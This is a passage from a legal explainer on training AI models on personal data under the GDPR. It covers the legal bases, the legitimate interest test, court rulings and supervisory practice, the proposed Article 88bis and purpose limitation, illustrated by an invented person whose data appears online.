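# Training AI on personal data: legal bases, and whether erasure can be honoured in a trained model

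## How personal data enters a model, and what the law asks of those who train it

Companies train AI models on very large collections of text, images and recordings, which contain information about people, including their names, jobs, opinions, illnesses and disputes. The main European law on such information is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR), which was adopted in 2016 and has applied since 2018. It allows a company to use information about a person only on one of six legal grounds, and it gives the person rights to object to the use and to have the data erased.

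Erasing personal data is simple when it is stored as a record. A shop that keeps a table of its customers can find one customer's row and delete it. A trained language model, an AI model that produces text, has no such row. It consists of numbers called weights, or parameters, which training adjusts and which determine the model's output. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), models usually contain no records that anyone could isolate, only parameters that represent probabilistic relationships in the data. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a chatbot's memory feature, which stores notes about a user for later conversations. The user can open those notes and remove one. Nobody can find and remove a person's information in the weights that way, although the model may still output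 it.

Take an invented person, Marta Lind, who lives in the EU and has left three traces online:

- (a) In 2012 a newspaper reported on a court case and named her. Copies of the report stand on some 40 websites.
- (b) She once wrote a single post about her illness on a public forum, under her own name.
- (c) She chats with an AI assistant whose provider trains its models on conversations.

### From web page to weights

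Developers gather much of their training text by web scraping, which means using automated tools to extract and store what public websites show. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft open for comment until 30 October, list news outlets, discussion forums and personal websites among the usual sources. Marta Lind's court report and forum post are on sites like these.

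Developers can use web pages that others have already scraped. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, archives billions of web pages, and others build cleaned collections from its archive. One of them, FineWeb-2, draws on 96 snapshots of the web from 2013 to April 2024. It contains roughly 3 trillion tokens (short chunks of text, often a word or part of one) in 5 billion documents, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a language model whose builders used parts of the collection. A snapshot preserves each page as it stood on the day of the crawl, so if the forum deletes Marta Lind's post in 2020, earlier snapshots of the page still contain it.

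OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text portion of the training data at more than 10 trillion tokens. The sources include Common Crawl, pages from OpenAI's own crawler, private datasets from third parties, machine-generated material and, subject to opt-outs, people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish such a summary, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that it must cover scraped data and user data. OpenAI describes the crawled sites only by type, for instance "community and general-interest sites", so Marta Lind could not learn from the summary whether her forum was among them.

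Her chats reach the model more directly, since the provider already has them. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of six chatbot developers' policies, found that all six train on chats by default and that most leave it to users to opt out. Sources differ on Anthropic's practice. Its *Model Training Notice* refers to chats where the user has "opted into" training, while *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language models, describes training as the default since September 2025, which users have to switch off. According to *Position*, Anthropic keeps the chats of people who opt out for 30 days and those of everyone else for up to five years.

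Developers then clean the data. They strip out menus and boilerplate, drop poor-quality pages, and remove duplicates, partly because a model is more likely to memorise (retain and reproduce) text that appears many times in its training data. This should remove exact copies of the court report, but copies that a site has shortened, retitled or surrounded with readers' comments can survive.

Removing personal data is harder, as one careful attempt shows. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) documents the pipeline behind an open Swiss model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. The team's software replaced e-mail addresses, IP addresses and IBAN bank account numbers with neutral markers, since these have a fixed format that a search pattern can match. It did not look for names, which have no such format, so "Marta Lind" would have stayed in the text.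 The team also honoured robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner tells crawlers what to leave alone. They applied the January 2025 versions of these files to crawls going back to 2013, which removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. That is more than most developers do, but it respects only the wishes of site owners and gives no say to Marta Lind, who owns neither the newspaper's site nor the forum.

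A dataset can still contain a considerable amount of personal data after cleaning. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web, after its makers had cleaned it. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 images showed people's CVs and that the automatic face-blurring had missed at least 100 million real faces. These figures are for images, so we can't infer a rate for text from them, but CommonPool comes from the same Common Crawl archive that text datasets use.

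The developer then runs the cleaned text through the model, a stage known as pre-training. Suppose the text contains the sentence "Marta Lind appeared in court on Monday." The software feeds in "Marta Lind appeared in", and the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Say it gives "court" 2%. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook, write the quantity that training tries to increase as

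L(U) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here U is the text, uᵢ the token at position i, k the number of preceding tokens the model takes into account, and Θ the whole set of weights, which ranges from millions to over a trillion numbers. The formula adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. For "court" the term is log 0.02, or about −3.91. For each weight, the software works out whether a slight increase or decrease would raise L, and moves the weight a tiny step in that direction. Afterwards the model might give "court" a probability of 2.1%, which raises the term to about −3.86.

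That small shift, spread over the weights, is the sentence's only trace in the model. In practice, each step combines many texts, so the sentence's effect mixes with theirs from the start. Later steps, on texts about football or tax law, change the same weights again, over trillions of tokens. No log records how much of any weight came from Marta Lind's sentence.

Pre-training yields a model that can continue a text. To turn it into an assistant, developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, then adjust it again using ratings of its answers. Real conversations are useful at this stage, and one public collection, WildChat, holds over a million exchanges between people and ChatGPT. Marta Lind's chats can also enter here, and the weights change in the same kind of small steps as in pre-training.

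Once the company releases the model, the weights stay fixed while people use it, but the product around them can handle personal data too. An output filter, which sits outside the weights, can keep certain information from the user, for example by blocking any answer that contains a listed name. Many assistants can also search the web, and Anthropic notes that it may obtain personal data in the content that search providers return. If an assistant tells a stranger about the court case, the answer may have come from its weights or from one of the 40 pages it found online, and changing the weights would not stop it from finding those pages.

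The training text, meanwhile, does not vanish when training ends. Anthropic may use the same material again for newer models, and decides how long to keep it partly by how long the models trained on it stay in service. Marta Lind's data may therefore sit in six places at once:

| Place | What it may hold about Marta Lind | Can the operator find and delete an entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw corpus | The court report, its copies and the forum post, as the crawler found them | Yes, by searching for her name, though other organisations may hold their own copies |
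| Cleaned dataset | Whatever the filters let through | Yes, but this helps only with models that the developer has yet to train |
| Weights | The combined effect of every text about her | No, there is no entry |
| Logs | Her chats with the assistant | Yes, through her account |
| Search index | Web pages that name her today | Yes, page by page, though a new crawl may bring them back |
| Filter list | Her name, if the provider blocks answers about her | Yes, but deleting the name lifts the block |

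### Whose data it is, and who answers for it

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...", who is called the data subject. Identification can be indirect, so a text that omits Marta Lind's name but gives her town, her job and the date of the hearing may still be personal data. Information that anyone can read online is not exempt. Processing is defined just as widely, from collection and storage through use and disclosure to erasure, so a developer processes her data when it scrapes, filters or trains on the forum post. Whether the trained weights are themselves personal data is a harder question, and regulators and courts have had to take a position on it.

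Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that determines why and how personal data is processed. A processor acts on a controller's behalf. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft guidelines, explains which role each organisation has when several are involved in scraping. A scraping firm that follows the developer's documented instructions is a processor. If the firm and the developer agree the collection criteria together, they are joint controllers. A developer that acquires a ready-made dataset is a controller for what it does with the data, and cannot shift that responsibility to the seller. The GDPR also covers companies outside Europe that offer goods or services to people in the Union, where the processing relates to that offer.

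The European Data Protection Board distinguishes first-party data, which the controller collected from the data subject, from third-party data, which it got elsewhere. Marta Lind's chats are first-party data, and the provider knows her account and can write to her. The court report and the forum post are third-party data, and the developer that trains on them has never dealt with her.

### Six legal bases, of which one usually remains

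A controller needs at least one of the legal bases that the European Union lists in Article 6 of the GDPR:

- (a) Consent: the person has agreed to the processing for one or more specific purposes.
- (b) Contract: the processing is necessary to perform a contract with the person, or to take steps that the person asked for before signing one.
- (c) Legal obligation: the controller must process the data to comply with a law.
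- (d) Vital interests: the processing is necessary to protect the vital interests of the person or of someone else.
- (e) Public task: the processing is necessary for a task in the public interest or for the exercise of official authority.
- (f) Legitimate interest: the processing is necessary for a legitimate interest of the controller or a third party, and the person's own interests or rights do not override it.

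The Board does not rank the six legal bases, but most of them do not fit a company that trains on the web. No law obliges it to build a language model, building one saves no one's life, and the company holds no official authority. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it by a statement or a clear affirmative act. A developer that scrapes billions of pages has no contact with the people on them and often cannot tell who they are. Sidley reports that the Board therefore considers consent unlikely to be available, and that it does not accept publication as consent to scraping. When Marta Lind posted about her illness, she did not consent to scraping by a company she had never heard of. She also has no contract with the developer, so that basis does not apply either.

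The position is less clear-cut for Marta Lind's chats, because she has a contract with the provider, which could also ask for her consent with a button. But the contract basis covers only what is necessary to perform the contract, and an assistant can answer her questions without training on them. Consent would be workable, though the provider would have to leave out everyone who did not actively agree, and under Article 7 she could withdraw her consent at any time, as easily as she gave it. Withdrawal would not make the earlier training unlawful, but the provider would have to stop using her chats on that basis from then on.

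That leaves legitimate interest, which the large developers have generally chosen. Fortune's *Europe’s privacy watchdogs tell AI companies what they must do* (2024) described it as the vaguest basis, chosen because none of the others applies. Developers who rely on it must pass a three-step test of interest, necessity and balance, and most of the legal argument over training is about how strictly regulators apply that test.

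### Principles that hold whatever the basis

Even with a legal basis, every controller must follow the principles in Article 5. Several of these are hard to reconcile with web-scale training.

Processing must be lawful, fair and transparent. Transparency normally means telling people that their data is being used, but a developer cannot contact everyone on the web. The draft guidelines allow exceptions, case by case, where notifying people would take disproportionate effort. In the examples that Sidley reports, a dataset collected from many sources over 20 years, covering thousands or millions of people without direct identifiers, would probably qualify if the developer publishes a privacy notice, while a targeted collection on 5,000 identifiable people over two years probably would not.

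Under purpose limitation, a controller may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. This matters for chats that Marta Lind typed to get an answer. Under data minimisation, the controller may use only the data it needs, so the European Data Protection Board wants developers to define their collection criteria in advance, filter out certain kinds of data and leave out websites whose operators clearly oppose scraping.

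The accuracy principle requires the controller to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is inaccurate for its purpose. A 2012 newspaper report of a court judgment, for example, may have been accurate when published but misleading after a higher court reversed the judgment. The storage limitation principle limits how long data may be kept in a form that identifies people, so a developer that keeps its corpus for the next model has to justify how long it does so. The controller must also keep the data secure. Under the accountability principle, it must be able to demonstrate that it complies with all of these requirements, which is difficult for a developer that kept no record of what it trained on.

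Some personal data is also subject to stricter rules. Article 9 prohibits processing special-category data, such as information on health, religion or political opinions, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Article 9 clearly covers the forum post. Article 10 allows the processing of data on criminal convictions and offences only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it. If the 2012 case was a criminal one, Article 10 may cover the court report.

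### Who enforces the rules

Each member state has an independent supervisory authority that enforces the GDPR. When a company processes data across borders, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment takes the lead. For many of the largest technology companies, that country is Ireland, according to *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report by the Irish Data Protection Commission on its supervision of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both have Irish companies that are responsible for their European business.

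The European Data Protection Board brings the national authorities together and issues guidance to keep their decisions consistent. It adopted its opinion on AI models in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request, noting that the national authorities had no common position. The opinion gives the authorities a framework, but they still have to judge models case by case. Marta Lind can complain to the authority where she lives. If the developer has its European headquarters in Dublin, the Irish authority will normally lead the case.

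## Legitimate interest as the basis for training

For a developer that trains a model on scraped text, the three-step test in Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR works as an argument with three premises:

1. The developer pursues an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real.
2. It needs to process the personal data for that interest, and no less intrusive means would do.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data do not override the developer's interest.

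The developer may train on the data if all three conditions hold, but usually has no legal basis if any one fails. The third condition calls for particular care where the person is a child. The developer must set out its argument in writing before training starts, in a document the Irish Data Protection Commission calls a legitimate interests assessment. A supervisory authority or a court can reject the assessment on any of the three conditions.

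### An interest that is lawful, precise and real

An interest is the broader benefit a controller hopes to gain, while a purpose is what it wants the specific processing to achieve. For example, a company may have an interest in selling an assistant and process personal data for the purpose of training a model to continue text. The European Data Protection Board gave three examples of interests that can qualify as legitimate in its 2024 opinion: developing a conversational agent to assist users, developing a fraud detection system, and improving threat detection in an information system.

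Most developers want to make money, and a commercial interest can be a legitimate interest as long as it is not contrary to the law. This was disputed for some years, until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on it in October 2024, in case C-621/22. The Dutch lawn tennis association had passed its members' data to two sponsors for payment, one that sold sports goods and one that ran games of chance. The Dutch supervisory authority fined the association, on the view that an interest is legitimate only if a law recognises it, and the Court rejected that view.

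The requirement of lawfulness still excludes some projects. In a footnote to its opinion, the Board mentions targeted advertising to minors, the manipulative practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits, and processing that infringes copyright. A developer that trained on pirated books might therefore fail at the first step, even though copyright protects the books' authors, not the people they wrote about.

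The requirement of precision is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because its developer does not know whether customers will use it to translate contracts, write novels or look up their neighbours. An interest in "developing AI" could cover almost anything. In its draft guidelines on scraping, the European Data Protection Board recommends that such a developer state whether its objective is commercial, public or scientific, and whether the model is for use inside or outside the organisation. This narrows the interest very little, since "commercial, for outside customers" describes nearly every large model on the market, so the first step stops very few developers. A precise statement matters more at the two later steps, where the authority has to judge what the data is necessary for and how much benefit to weigh against the risks.

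### Necessity

The European Data Protection Board divides necessity into two questions: whether the processing serves the purpose, and whether an equally effective but less intrusive way exists. If a developer could reach its goal with a model trained on no personal data, the Board would regard the use of personal data as unnecessary. In its draft guidelines, it suggests that developers narrow their collection criteria instead of scraping the internet broadly. It also mentions pseudonymised text, in which placeholders replace names, and synthetic text, which software generates. But it accepts that data minimisation does not forbid training on large volumes of data.

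The draft guidelines refer to an "equally effective" alternative to using personal data. On that standard, a developer can reject training without personal data whenever it produces a slightly worse model. A footnote in the 2024 opinion quotes a looser standard, which Advocate General Poiares Maduro, an adviser to the Court of Justice, proposed in a 2008 case about Germany's central register of foreign nationals. He argued that the alternative need only "perform adequately", even if the register is more effective or convenient. On that standard, a developer would have to explain why a somewhat weaker model would not be good enough. The Board does not say which standard it prefers for AI models, and the outcome of many assessments could depend on the choice.

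The necessity test applies to the processing as a whole, not to each person's data. A sceptic can also object that no particular person's data is necessary, since a model that never saw Marta Lind's forum post would write just as well, and the same is true of almost every private person in the corpus. But nobody can reliably remove every private person from trillions of tokens, and a corpus without people would lack most news, history and biography. Names remain even in the Apertus training data.

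The reply holds for personal data that a developer cannot avoid, but not for data it could easily leave out, such as patient forums or online directories of people's addresses. The Apertus team left out pages that site owners had closed to crawlers, so narrowing the collection is at least feasible, though a developer may still argue that it reduces quality.

The second step, necessity, is oddly easier to pass for a scraper that has no contact with Marta Lind than for the provider of her chatbot. In the tennis case, the Court of Justice pointed out that the association could have informed its members beforehand and asked whether they agreed. The Board infers that less intrusive means may exist where the controller deals with people directly, but not where it has no contact with them.

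### Weighing the two sides

The third step is the balancing test. The developer names the interests on both sides, estimates the effect on the people concerned, and asks whether their interests override its own. In its draft guidelines, the European Data Protection Board counts people's interest in controlling their own data against the developer. It also fears that people who know that companies scrape everything will censor themselves, in part because a model connected to a search tool might identify someone who wrote anonymously. More private data weighs more heavily against the developer, and financial and location data can weigh heavily even though they are not special-category data. The Board also counts scale against the developer, since scraping indiscriminately collects large amounts of data about many people.

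The balancing test also takes account of a model's benefits. In its opinion, the Board mentions models that give people better access to healthcare, education or information. An authority may find that such benefits decide the test in the developer's favour, but only on the facts of the case.

The difficulty of deleting data from a trained model, which the Board concedes in the draft guidelines, also affects the balancing test. If a developer misjudges the balance, the person may have no adequate remedy. This is a reason to give the risk more weight before training than it would get for an ordinary database.

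### What people can reasonably expect

The balance depends largely on what people could reasonably expect. The leading case is C-252/21, which the Court of Justice decided in July 2023. The German competition authority had barred Meta from combining what it learned about people outside Facebook with their Facebook accounts unless they consented. The Court held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect the operator to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent. It also considered "product improvement", the purpose in that case closest to training a model. The Court did not rule this out as a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could override users' interests, especially where the user was a child. Its reasons were the scale of the processing, the effect on users and the fact that they could not reasonably expect it.

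The Board applies the same idea to scraping. A line in a privacy policy does not by itself create an expectation. The Board gives two examples in the draft guidelines. People who upload data to a freely accessible platform can reasonably expect developers to collect it if the platform does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that it may happen. They cannot reasonably expect this if the platform blocks crawlers through robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and states that it does not allow the use of its users' data for developing AI.

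Relying on people's expectations risks circularity, because the more companies scrape, the more widely people know about it, and the weaker the claim that they did not expect it. The Board replies that general awareness does not mean people expect every use, by every company, of every kind of data. That helps, but it doesn't settle which date counts. Recital 47 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory passages before its articles, refers to expectations at the time the data was collected. For a post from 2012, this could mean 2012, when nobody expected language models, or the year the developer's crawler fetched the page, when many people did.

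### Measures that count and duties that do not

A developer that fails the balancing test can try to change the result with mitigating measures, which reduce the effect on people. The European Data Protection Board distinguishes these from measures the law already requires, so complying with the rest of the GDPR does not count in the developer's favour.

| What the GDPR requires anyway | What a developer can add |
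|---|---|
| Consider an objection that a person makes on grounds relating to her situation | Let anyone opt out without giving reasons, before training starts |
| Erase data where one of the grounds in Article 17 applies | Erase it on request even where none applies |
| Make public the information that Article 14 lists | Publish the collection criteria and an updated list of scraped sites |
| Collect only the personal data it needs | Leave time between collection and training, so that people can use their rights |

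Other measures on the Board's list include replacing names with fake ones, leaving out publications that could put particular people at risk, and letting people report that a model has reproduced their data. The Board gives two examples of their effect. An organisation that collects voice recordings to build a voice generator without measures against malicious reuse cannot rely on legitimate interest. A developer of a text model may generally rely on it if the developer uses only freely accessible material that the people concerned have manifestly made public themselves, respects copyright, limits memorisation, restricts problematic outputs, makes it easy for people to use their rights and names its sources.

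Few large developers could fit the second description, because the web is full of text that people have written about others. *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026), from the French authority CNIL, is less demanding about sources but similar in structure. It generally accepts legitimate interest as the basis for scraping and requires the developer to add measures that reduce its effects.

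It is sometimes hard to tell which measures are required and which count as additional mitigation. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines treat excluding sites that clearly oppose scraping as part of data minimisation. The Board's 2024 opinion lists the same exclusion as a possible mitigating measure, provided the developer did not already need it to pass the necessity test. A developer that honours robots.txt therefore cannot know in advance whether an authority will count this as mitigation.

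*Regulating the irreversible* (privacyworld.blog, 2026), a commentary on the draft guidelines, raises a more basic objection. It argues that output filters and prompt restrictions do not reduce the interference with people's rights, since the data stays in the weights and the filter only keeps it out of the output. On this view, if such measures can tip the balance, the authority ends up judging the processing by the developer's effort instead of its effect on people.

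The Board could answer that the effect on people includes what strangers learn about them, and that it tells authorities to consider how likely the harmful consequences are. A filter that stops a chatbot from repeating an old court case does make harm less likely. But it does not protect people's interest in controlling their data, which the Board itself includes in the balancing test, and it stops working once anyone can download the weights and run them without the filter. The objection therefore holds for training itself, but is weaker for the later use of a model that only its developer runs.

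### The test on two of Marta Lind's traces

In the case of the 2012 court report on 40 websites, a developer that wants to sell an assistant has a legitimate interest. It can also argue that a language model needs news text, though the model does not need Marta Lind's name. The Board's suggestions include masking names, particularly for language models, where the content about a person often does not matter to the result. But software that detects names makes mistakes, and replacing every name would also remove the ministers and novelists whom a model should know. The developer can therefore argue that no alternative is equally effective, and on the stricter reading of necessity it would probably succeed.

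The balance is less favourable. She did not publish the report, so the Board's example of the acceptable text model does not cover it. Anyone named in a newspaper in 2012 could expect readers, and perhaps search engines, to find the article, but it is hard to argue that she could expect a company to train a commercial model on it more than a decade later. In the developer's favour, the newspaper made the article freely available, and the developer can remove duplicates and offer an opt-out in advance. Using the report might pass the balancing test with such measures, but probably should not without them. If the case was criminal, Article 10 may also apply, in which case legitimate interest alone would not be enough.

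The result is different for the forum post, because she wrote it herself, under her own name, where everyone could read it. The Board's rule of thumb is that people who do this are more likely to expect others to process the data. But the post is about her illness, and more sensitive data weighs more heavily against processing. The outcome may then depend on the forum's settings. She could expect scraping if the forum warned members that it was possible, but not if it blocked crawlers and told them so. She may never have read either notice, and the operator may have changed the settings since. Even if the processing passed the test, it would also need an exception under Article 9 because the post contains health data.

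The developer makes one assessment for a corpus of billions of pages, so nobody will carry out this analysis for her individually. She appears in the assessment only as a type of person, either a private person in old news or a member of a forum. That assessment has to cover both traces, even though they lead to different answers.

### The Cologne ruling on Meta

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied the test to AI training in May 2025, in case 15 UKl 2/25. Meta had announced that from 27 May it would train its models on public posts and comments by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU. The consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the court for an injunction. The court heard the case on 22 May and refused the injunction the next day.

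The court accepted that training was a legitimate interest. It found that Meta could not achieve its aim as effectively by less intrusive means, because training requires large amounts of data that nobody could reliably and completely anonymise with reasonable effort. In weighing Meta's interest against those of the people whose data it used, the court considered that Meta used only posts that were already public and that search engines could find. Meta had also announced its plans in 2024, informed users in its apps, and removed direct identifiers such as names, e-mail addresses and postal addresses from the training data. The court also gave weight to users' ability to object or make their posts private. It acknowledged that the posts contained data about third parties, including minors, but still found that Meta's interest prevailed. It noted that the Irish authority, which supervises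 Meta, had not taken action against the plan.

Critics have attacked the reasoning on necessity. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, had argued in a letter to Meta that same month that OpenAI and the French company Mistral built better models without access to a social network. That is a strong point if Meta's purpose is simply to build a competitive model. It is weaker against Meta's publicly stated purpose of making its AI reflect European languages, cultures and ways of speaking, since European posts are plainly useful for that. The wording of the interest matters because a narrow enough description can make almost any dataset necessary.

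The reliance on opt-outs can also be criticised. People who appear in a friend's post cannot change its settings, and people without an account would not have seen the notices in the apps. Users received the notices long after writing many of their posts. The court ruled in summary proceedings, which require only a provisional view of the facts and the law, so another court could reach a different result after a full trial.

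The ruling gives limited help to companies that scrape, because the court relied on Meta's ability to notify its users and let them object. Developers have no direct relationship with the newspaper's readers or the forum's members. Companies that train on their own users' data face the separate question of whether the new use is compatible with the purpose for which they collected the data.

### How the Irish authority checks assessments

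Few disputes about training reach a court. As lead authority, the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) sees many of the assessments, and it published a report on this work in September 2026. According to Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, the DPC dealt with around 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025 and reviewed thousands of pages of risk assessments and compliance documents.

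Companies engage with the Data Protection Commission (DPC) voluntarily, and the DPC tries to influence products before launch. In the summary accompanying its *DPC AI Insights Report*, it names the use of legitimate interest for AI training as a critical area of focus. It claims significant improvements on legal basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children. Most of its engagements ended in recommendations.

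Transparency came up more often than any other issue, and Woollacott reports that 72% of the supervision unit's decisions involved it. It bears directly on the balancing test, because people can hardly expect processing they have not been told about. The Commission told companies that explaining the processing afterwards does not make up for failing to inform people beforehand. It also criticised notices that are hard to find or placed inside features people do not use.

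LinkedIn's case illustrates what a recommendation can achieve. The company told the Commission in March 2025 that it intended to train generative AI on the data of its members in Europe. According to LexisNexis' *Irish DPC prompts LinkedIn to narrow and justify GDPR legitimate interests* (2025), LinkedIn had to narrow its plans and explain them better, justify its reliance on legitimate interest, protect minors and offer an opt-out. The Commission stressed that it had not approved the training and would continue to monitor it, so by its own account, letting a company go ahead does not mean finding its processing lawful. This bears on the Cologne ruling, where the judges treated the Commission's decision not to intervene as support for Meta. According to Newman's *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis* (2026), a commissioner confirmed in April 2026 that the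 authority can review whether developers apply the balancing test correctly.

The Data Protection Commission has since taken a firmer position. In its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026), it declared that training on private communications is a serious intrusion and does not comply with the GDPR. Several companies had planned to train on data that AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf, extract from private message services. After talks with the Commission, they committed not to. An agent with access to a friend's inbox would also see Marta Lind's messages to that friend, and she would probably never know. The Commission specifically mentioned such third parties. Commitments like the companies' can be quick and effective, but they do not produce a reasoned decision that Lind or other companies could read and test in court.

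Companies have no general obligation to publish their legitimate interest assessments. The European Data Protection Board only asks authorities to consider whether a developer has published its balancing test, and to treat publication as a point in favour of transparency and fairness.

### A special rule for AI: from Article 88c to Article 88bis

The European Commission wants legislation to remove any doubt on the matter. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital rules that included a new Article 88c of the GDPR. This article would let a controller rely on legitimate interest where it needed personal data to develop or operate an AI system or model, unless the person's interests overrode the controller's or another law explicitly required consent. The controller would have to apply safeguards, including data minimisation in the choice of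 sources, protection against disclosure of data that remained in the model, greater transparency and an unconditional right to object.

In a joint opinion in February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, saw no need for a special article, because the Board's 2024 opinion already allowed developers to rely on legitimate interest where they met the conditions. In the spring the article disappeared from the drafts of the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate. Ireland took over the Council's rotating presidency in July and brought the article back in September. Campaigners protested at once, and The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) quoted Schrems as warning that everything people had ever entered into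 digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies.

On 21 October the Council nevertheless agreed its negotiating position, in which the provision is called Article 88bis. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), which announced the position, presents the whole package as a simplification of rules on data protection, privacy and cyber reporting. On this view the article would write into the GDPR what the Board already accepts and leave people's existing protections in place. The text refers to the right to object in Article 21 and the duty in Article 24 to take technical and organisational measures.

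Schrems's organisation, noyb, reads the agreed text very differently. According to its *AI* (2026), the text would presume that a company's interest prevails whenever it processes personal data "in the context of AI", even if the data is decades old or belongs to people who were never its customers. noyb adds that the references to Articles 21 and 24 give people nothing new, because both articles already apply to such processing. It also expects American companies, which hold far more data than their European competitors, to gain the most.

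The two readings differ over how many of the three premises the article would settle. If it settles only the first, it changes little, because very few developers fail at that step now. A developer would still have to show that it needs the data and that people's interests do not override its own. If the article also creates a presumption on the third premise, the developer would no longer have to show that the balance favours it. Instead, Marta Lind would have to show why an old court report about her is an exception, without access to the developer's corpus or its reasoning.

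noyb is right that a reference to existing articles is not a safeguard. The Commission's original version was more generous on this point, since an unconditional right to object goes beyond Article 21, which asks for grounds relating to the person's situation. But "automatically lawful", as noyb puts it, goes too far if the article still allows the person's interests to override the company's. Courts would probably have to decide how much weight the presumption carries.

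Since 5 February 2026, British law has had a category of "recognised legitimate interests", which lets an organisation skip the full balancing test in specified circumstances, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *EMEA Data Privacy, Digital Regulation & AI* (2026) explains. The list includes preventing crime, responding to emergencies and protecting vulnerable people, but not training commercial AI models. The British legislature reserved the shortcut for interests that most people would put above their own in an emergency, whereas the EU's proposal concerns a mainly commercial one.

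Opinion among practitioners is mixed. *Legitimate Interests for Data in AI Training* (2025), by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, an industry-backed think tank, argues that legitimate interest can be the right basis for training. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) describes the proposal as allowing companies to use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent, and reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals surveyed in Ireland's financial sector opposed it. The sample is small and comes from one industry. Article 6(1)(f) already permits such use without consent if a company passes the three steps.

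Accounts of the Council vote conflict. noyb counts Germany among the supporters, while the German news site netzpolitik.org has reported otherwise. The article can become law only if the European Parliament and the Council agree on the same text, which they had not done by early December 2026. Until they do, developers must pass the full three-step test, guided mainly by the Board's opinion and its draft guidelines.

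## Purpose limitation and the reuse of data for training

A developer that passes the three-step test has a legal basis but can still breach the principle of purpose limitation. Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, a controller must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. So the controller must choose and state a purpose before collecting the data.

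According to guidance on AI from the French authority, CNIL, a purpose is specified if the controller defines it when the project starts, explicit if people can know and understand it, and legitimate if it fits the organisation's tasks. Several other principles depend on the purpose, because nobody can judge which data a controller needs, or how long it may keep them, without knowing what they are for.

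A company can have a legal basis for training on personal data without a compatible purpose, or the reverse. An online shop may well have a legitimate interest in training a customer-service chatbot, and it could use sample dialogues that it commissions. If it uses customers' letters of complaint about late parcels instead, its interest is the same, but the customers wrote to get a refund, so the shop has to show that training is compatible with that purpose. If the provider of an AI assistant tells a user at sign-up that it will train on her chats, training is one of the purposes for which it collects them, so it is not incompatible. But if the user's interests override the provider's, the training is still unlawful because it has no legal basis.

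Recital 50 of the GDPR states that a compatible reuse needs no legal basis separate from the one that allowed the collection. CNIL's *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024) is stricter, stating that the controller always needs a valid legal basis for the reuse and must inform people of it. The difference matters for chats, which the provider collects under its contract with Marta Lind, because that contract does not in itself cover training. On a literal reading of the recital, the provider could still rely on the contract if training were a compatible reuse. On CNIL's reading, it needs a basis that fits training itself, in practice legitimate interest or consent.

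### When a controller has to test for compatibility

Article 6(4) sets out how a controller decides whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one. The controller can skip this test if the people concerned consent to the new use, or if EU or national law provides for it. According to CNIL, the controller can also skip the test for any purpose, even a secondary one, that it planned and announced when it collected the data. For example, a company that told its customers from the start that a contractor would use their data to improve an algorithm does not have to run the test for that use.

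This gives companies a reason to announce training early and in broad terms. How broad the terms can legally be depends on how precisely a company must state its purpose, which is the most disputed part of the rule.

CNIL applies the compatibility test when the controller that collected the data wants to use it differently, including by publishing or sharing it. If the forum where Marta Lind wrote about her illness sells its archive to an AI developer, the forum must first check that the sale is compatible with the reason it holds her post. If the developer scrapes the post instead, training is the original purpose of its collection, so on this reading the compatibility test does not apply. Her post ends up in the same corpus either way. The developer must still pass the balancing test, but the forum must also pass the compatibility test.

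The buyer of a dataset has a lighter duty. CNIL does not expect it to check that the seller followed every rule, and minor faults in the original collection do not rule out reuse. But the buyer may not use a dataset that is manifestly unlawful, such as one from a data leak. The buyer should check that the description names the source, that no authority or court has ordered the data deleted, and that there is no clear doubt about how the seller obtained it. In France, knowingly reusing an illegal dataset may also be a criminal offence.

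In its 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board left the compatibility test in Article 6(4) to the national authorities, and its draft guidelines on scraping do not cover data that an organisation already holds. A company that wants to train on its own users' data therefore depends mainly on national guidance such as CNIL's.

### The five factors on three reuses

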